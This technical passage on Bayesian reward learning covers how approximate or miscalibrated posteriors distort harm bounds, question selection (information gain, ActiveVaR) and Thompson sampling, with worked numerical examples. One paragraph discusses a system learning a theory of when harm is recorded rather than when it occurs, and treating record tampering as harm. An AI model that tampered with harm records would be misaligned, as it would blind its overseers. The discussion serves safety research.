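Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a neural network that learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements, including statements about harm. A separate program would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. They suggest a safety margin for approximation error. For example, if the network's estimates are within 0.3 percentage points of the exact posterior, a 1% limit becomes a 0.7% limit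 on the estimate. If the error could reach 2 points, no estimate would be low enough. They also warn that the network may still be overconfident on rare questions after any finite amount of training.

The margin covers only the difference between the network and the exact posterior, and the safety guarantee is explicitly relative to that posterior, not to the truth. The 2024 bounds likewise require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. If the prior excludes it, the posterior may concentrate on theories that badly underestimate harm. Including several human models reduces this risk. With the earlier pair of models, one for a judge who favours length and one for a judge who doesn't, the cautious bound would use whichever implied the greater harm.

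The guarantee can also fail if people record harm incorrectly. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with a theory about when someone records it. The two make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data can't distinguish them, and a small enough α keeps both in the set. Once the records start to miss real harm, the theory about records fits the data better, and more data will make the system more confident in this wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system could try to avoid the first such failure by treating any tampering with the records as harm.

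## Does a wrong spread change what an AI asks?

In the off-switch game, the robot can ask only about the action it is considering. A system that learns rewards can often choose among many questions, and it uses its reward posterior to estimate which answers would be most useful. A wrong spread can therefore distort both which data the system collects and how it uses them.

### Rules for choosing a question

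The expected information gain (EIG) of a question measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. For a question x and existing data D,

EIG(x) = E[ln P(answer | R, x) − ln P(answer | x, D)].

The average is over reward functions R drawn from the posterior and answers simulated with the human model. P(answer | x, D) is the answer's probability averaged over the whole posterior. The score equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain if the reward were known, so a question scores highly only if plausible rewards predict different answers.

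A simpler rule is to ask where the person's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail. One of their gridworlds has a "jail" square that the agent can't leave. All five actions there have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational person chooses at random. The action is as unpredictable as possible, but seeing it reveals nothing about the reward. A system using this rule asked about the jail every time, whereas two information-gain rules led to an optimal policy within 10 questions in all 16 runs.

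The difference between the action probabilities that the reward functions predict for the person is a better guide, but it can still lead to useless questions. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1. The two reward functions give different probabilities that the person will choose the better action, but the same action is better under both.

ActiveVaR, the rule that Brown and colleagues proposed, queries the state where the current policy's plausible regret is greatest. For each state, it calculates how much the policy would lose under each sampled reward function, compared with the best policy for that function, and takes the 95% quantile of these losses. In one gridworld test, each round took 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for an earlier information-gain method that learned more per question.

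ActiveVaR stops asking when the highest loss quantile falls below a threshold. Suppose the policy chooses A over B, and the exact posterior for A's advantage has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The 95% quantile of the loss is 0.64, so with a threshold of 0.1 the system keeps asking. If an approximation halves the standard deviation, the quantile drops to 0 and the system stops, although B still has a 16% chance of being better under the exact posterior.

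Bajgar and colleagues prove a guarantee for their PAC-EIG rule, which seeks information about where the current policy makes mistakes. Until some policy is likely enough to be nearly optimal, at least one question has a minimum expected information gain, so learning can't get stuck. That minimum is so small that, with the settings of their 8 × 8 grid and a 10% allowance for failure, their formula permits about 15 trillion questions. In practice, a version of the rule eliminated regret on a 10 × 10 grid within 50 questions. But the system uses its own posterior to judge whether a policy is good enough, so an overconfident posterior can make it stop asking too early.

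### A useful question valued at almost nothing

In this invented example, A and B differ in reward by 2, but the system doesn't know which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the person picks the better option 88% of the time. The system starts at 50:50 and asks once. The person picks A, which raises the probability that A is better to 88%.

If the system asked again and the answers were independent, the person would pick A with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. The entropy of this prediction is 0.514, and 0.365 would remain if the reward were known. The question's EIG is the difference, 0.149.

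Suppose a clerk enters the first answer four times. The posterior probability that A is better rises to 99.97%, and the expected information gain (EIG) of asking again falls to 0.0005, about 1/290 of the correct value.

Suppose the system asks only when the EIG is at least 0.01. With the correct posterior, it asks until one option is three answers ahead, which takes about four questions on average and leaves a 0.25% chance of choosing the worse option. With the clerk's records, it stops after one question and has a 12% chance of choosing the worse option.

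More data would correct this mistake. If asked again, the person would have a 21% chance of picking B, and even if the clerk entered that answer four times too, the posterior would return to 50:50. A system would eventually recover if it received answers whether or not it asked for them, but if it asks only when asking seems worthwhile, it never gets the answer that would show it was overconfident.

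Estimating the EIG from too few samples can also make a useful question look worthless. Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 experiments used 20 sampled reward functions. If A is two answers ahead in the example, the EIG is 0.027. But there is a 70% chance that all 20 samples favour A, which makes the estimate exactly zero. Fresh samples in the next round could correct this, unless the system has already stopped.

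If the posterior is too narrow in some directions but not others, the system may also ask the wrong questions. In the earlier example of two rewards with a correlation of 0.9, the independent approximation gave their sum and their difference the same variance. The next table shows the EIG of a question about each, assuming the system currently expects the options to be evenly matched.

| Question | EIG, exact posterior | EIG, independent approximation |
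|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Both A and B, or an option with a known reward? | 0.22 | 0.042 |

The question about both A and B is really almost ten times as informative, but the approximation values the two equally.

### Experiments with AVRIL and QVIRL

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared how well ValueWalk, QVIRL and AVRIL choose questions in random gridworlds. Each system could request up to 30 five-step demonstrations, and chose each starting square by how much it expected to learn about the reward. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about 10 questions.

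Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty didn't change enough in response to new data. This fits the earlier calculation, in which repeating a demonstration left AVRIL's variance unchanged. The system can then rate a question as highly after asking it as before. But AVRIL's means are biased too, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the failure the spread caused.

AVRIL also required an extra step, because the information-gain calculation needs a distribution over Q-values. The researchers sampled rewards from AVRIL's posterior and solved the planning problem for each, which requires knowing the environment's rules.

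In the two earlier studies, Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL and set it aside because they found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for active learning. Neither study gives figures for this. The three papers share several researchers, so they aren't independent evidence.

QVIRL also clearly beat random questioning in Lunar Lander, whether it chose questions by information gain or ActiveVaR. This shows that its uncertainty is informative, but there was no trusted sampler to show how close its choices were to those based on the exact posterior.

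### Thompson sampling with approximate posteriors

Thompson sampling is a method for systems that learn from the results of their own actions. In each round, the system draws one reward function from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. The system tries uncertain actions often at first, then less often as the posterior narrows. With an exact posterior and suitable assumptions, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

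Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that a small constant error in the posterior can make regret grow linearly, so the average loss does not fall to zero. They measure the error between the exact posterior p and the approximation q with α-divergences. At α = 0 the divergence is KL(q‖p), which variational inference minimises, and at α = 1 it is KL(p‖q).

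An approximation can cause too much exploration. Suppose p now puts almost all its probability on option 1 being better, but q always leaves a 1% probability that option 2 is better. KL(p‖q) is only about 0.01, yet the system chooses the worse option in 1% of rounds forever.

An approximation can also explore too little. Suppose option 1 is better, but the prior gives a 90% probability that option 2 is. If the approximation q drops the other 10%, its error, KL(q‖p), is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, and the system always chooses option 2. If the results of option 2 give no evidence about which option is better, p stays at 90% and the error stays at 0.105. With a less misleading prior, the error would have to be larger to have this effect.

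| Divergence kept below a constant | Possible cause of linear regret | Does forced exploration guarantee a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| α ≤ 0, including KL(q‖p) | Too little exploration | Yes |
| α between 0 and 1 | Too little or too much exploration | No |
| α ≥ 1, including KL(p‖q) | Too much exploration | No |

Forced exploration means choosing an option at random with a probability that shrinks slowly. A probability of 1/t in round t, for example, adds only about 10 random choices in the first 10,000 rounds. Phan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the rewards and the prior, forced exploration makes the average regret approach zero for α ≤ 0, even if the error is large.

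Another simulation had two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The prior means were misleading, at 0.1 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 rounds, regret was higher than with the exact posterior both when the standard deviations were 4.5 times the correct size and when they were 0.3 times the correct size. Forced exploration helped only when the standard deviations were too small.

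The narrow posterior did badly because it made the system slow to try option 1. Once the system has learned that option 2 is worth 0.5, a sample from the exact posterior favours option 1 about 21% of the time, so the system should try it within about 5 rounds. A sample from the narrow posterior favours option 1 only 0.4% of the time, so the average wait is about 260 rounds. The system does eventually try option 1, whereas the failure in the theorem is permanent.

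Later work on linear bandits, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features, supports this distinction. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, prove that Thompson sampling keeps its usual upper bound on the growth of regret if two α-divergences between the exact and approximate posteriors stay below a constant, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0. Limiting only one of them isn't enough in general. A normal approximation whose standard deviations are all wrong by the same fixed factor meets both conditions for suitable values of α, but an approximation that misses a whole peak of the posterior doesn't.

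The constants in the bound can get much worse, though. If the divergence at α = 2 can be as large as 1, one factor in the formula rises from about 6 to 119. In simulations with 10 options and up to 1,000 rounds, Huang and colleagues found that an approximation that took less computation by ignoring correlations when inverting a matrix performed about as well as the exact calculation.

These theorems apply to systems that observe the reward of each action. A system that learns from a person's answers has a similar problem when it acts without asking, because it may learn nothing about whether the person would have preferred the alternative. Its version of forced exploration would be to ask an occasional random question, which is usually safer than taking a random action.

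### Tempering and the choice of questions

Tempering with η = 0.25 would fix the stopping problem in the example with the clerk. It restores the 88% probability that A is better, and with it the EIG of 0.149. But it can also prolong questioning that is no longer useful. In a large sample, after n independent answers about a pair of options, the EIG of one more is approximately

1/(2ηn).

If the system stops when the EIG falls to 0.001, it asks about 500 questions per pair at η = 1 and 2,000 at η = 0.25. The share of wins cancels out of the formula, so the system asks the same number of extra questions even when the person is nearly indifferent between the two options, so the answers are mostly noise. The variance that PreferenceEKF adds before each update also keeps questions from losing all their value.

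A constant η doesn't change which of these questions looks best. In the earlier example where the clerk entered each A–B judgement four times and each C–D judgement once, another question about A and B is worth four times as much as one about C and D. But both pairs have 100 records, so the system values the two questions equally at every η.

Coarsening, which caps the effective number of answers, can cause too much exploration. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.2 and the cap is 33 answers. The posterior standard deviation stays at about 0.35 however much data arrives, so a Thompson sampler would choose the worse option in 28% of rounds. Its regret would grow linearly even if the model of the human were correct.

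*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) widens the distribution only where the data are poor. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The method identifies such neglected features from the demonstrations, discards what the robot inferred about them, and keeps what it learned about the others. It also pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The robot then asks mostly about the neglected features.

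In simulations, the robot earned 13.0% more reward with this method than with the standard one after 5 questions, and 11.3% more after 10. When the method misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and the robot started from a worse estimate. Unlike tempering, the method also resets the estimates for neglected features to zero, so the gains may not come entirely from representing uncertainty better.

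Merker and colleagues also told people which neglected feature to focus on, and had the robot assume they ignored all the others. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting distribution and these instructions improved the learned reward. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Some participants said they preferred to balance several features themselves. If they did this when answering, the robot would misinterpret their choices.

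Asking more questions does little good if the model of the human is wrong in the same way about every answer. With the judge whose preference for length inflates the estimated gap from 1.0 to 1.386, a system that asks until its posterior standard deviation reaches 0.25 needs 100 answers at η = 1 and 400 at η = 0.25. Its 90% intervals contain the true gap 54% of the time in the first case and 58% in the second.

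The system may also never ask for the earlier comparison between an answer and its padded copy, which would reveal the error. A human model without a length term predicts a 50:50 choice under every reward function, because the two answers are equally good. The EIG of this comparison is therefore zero at every η. If the designer adds a length bonus with a prior standard deviation of 1, the EIG rises to 0.09, compared with 0.005 for asking about A and B again.
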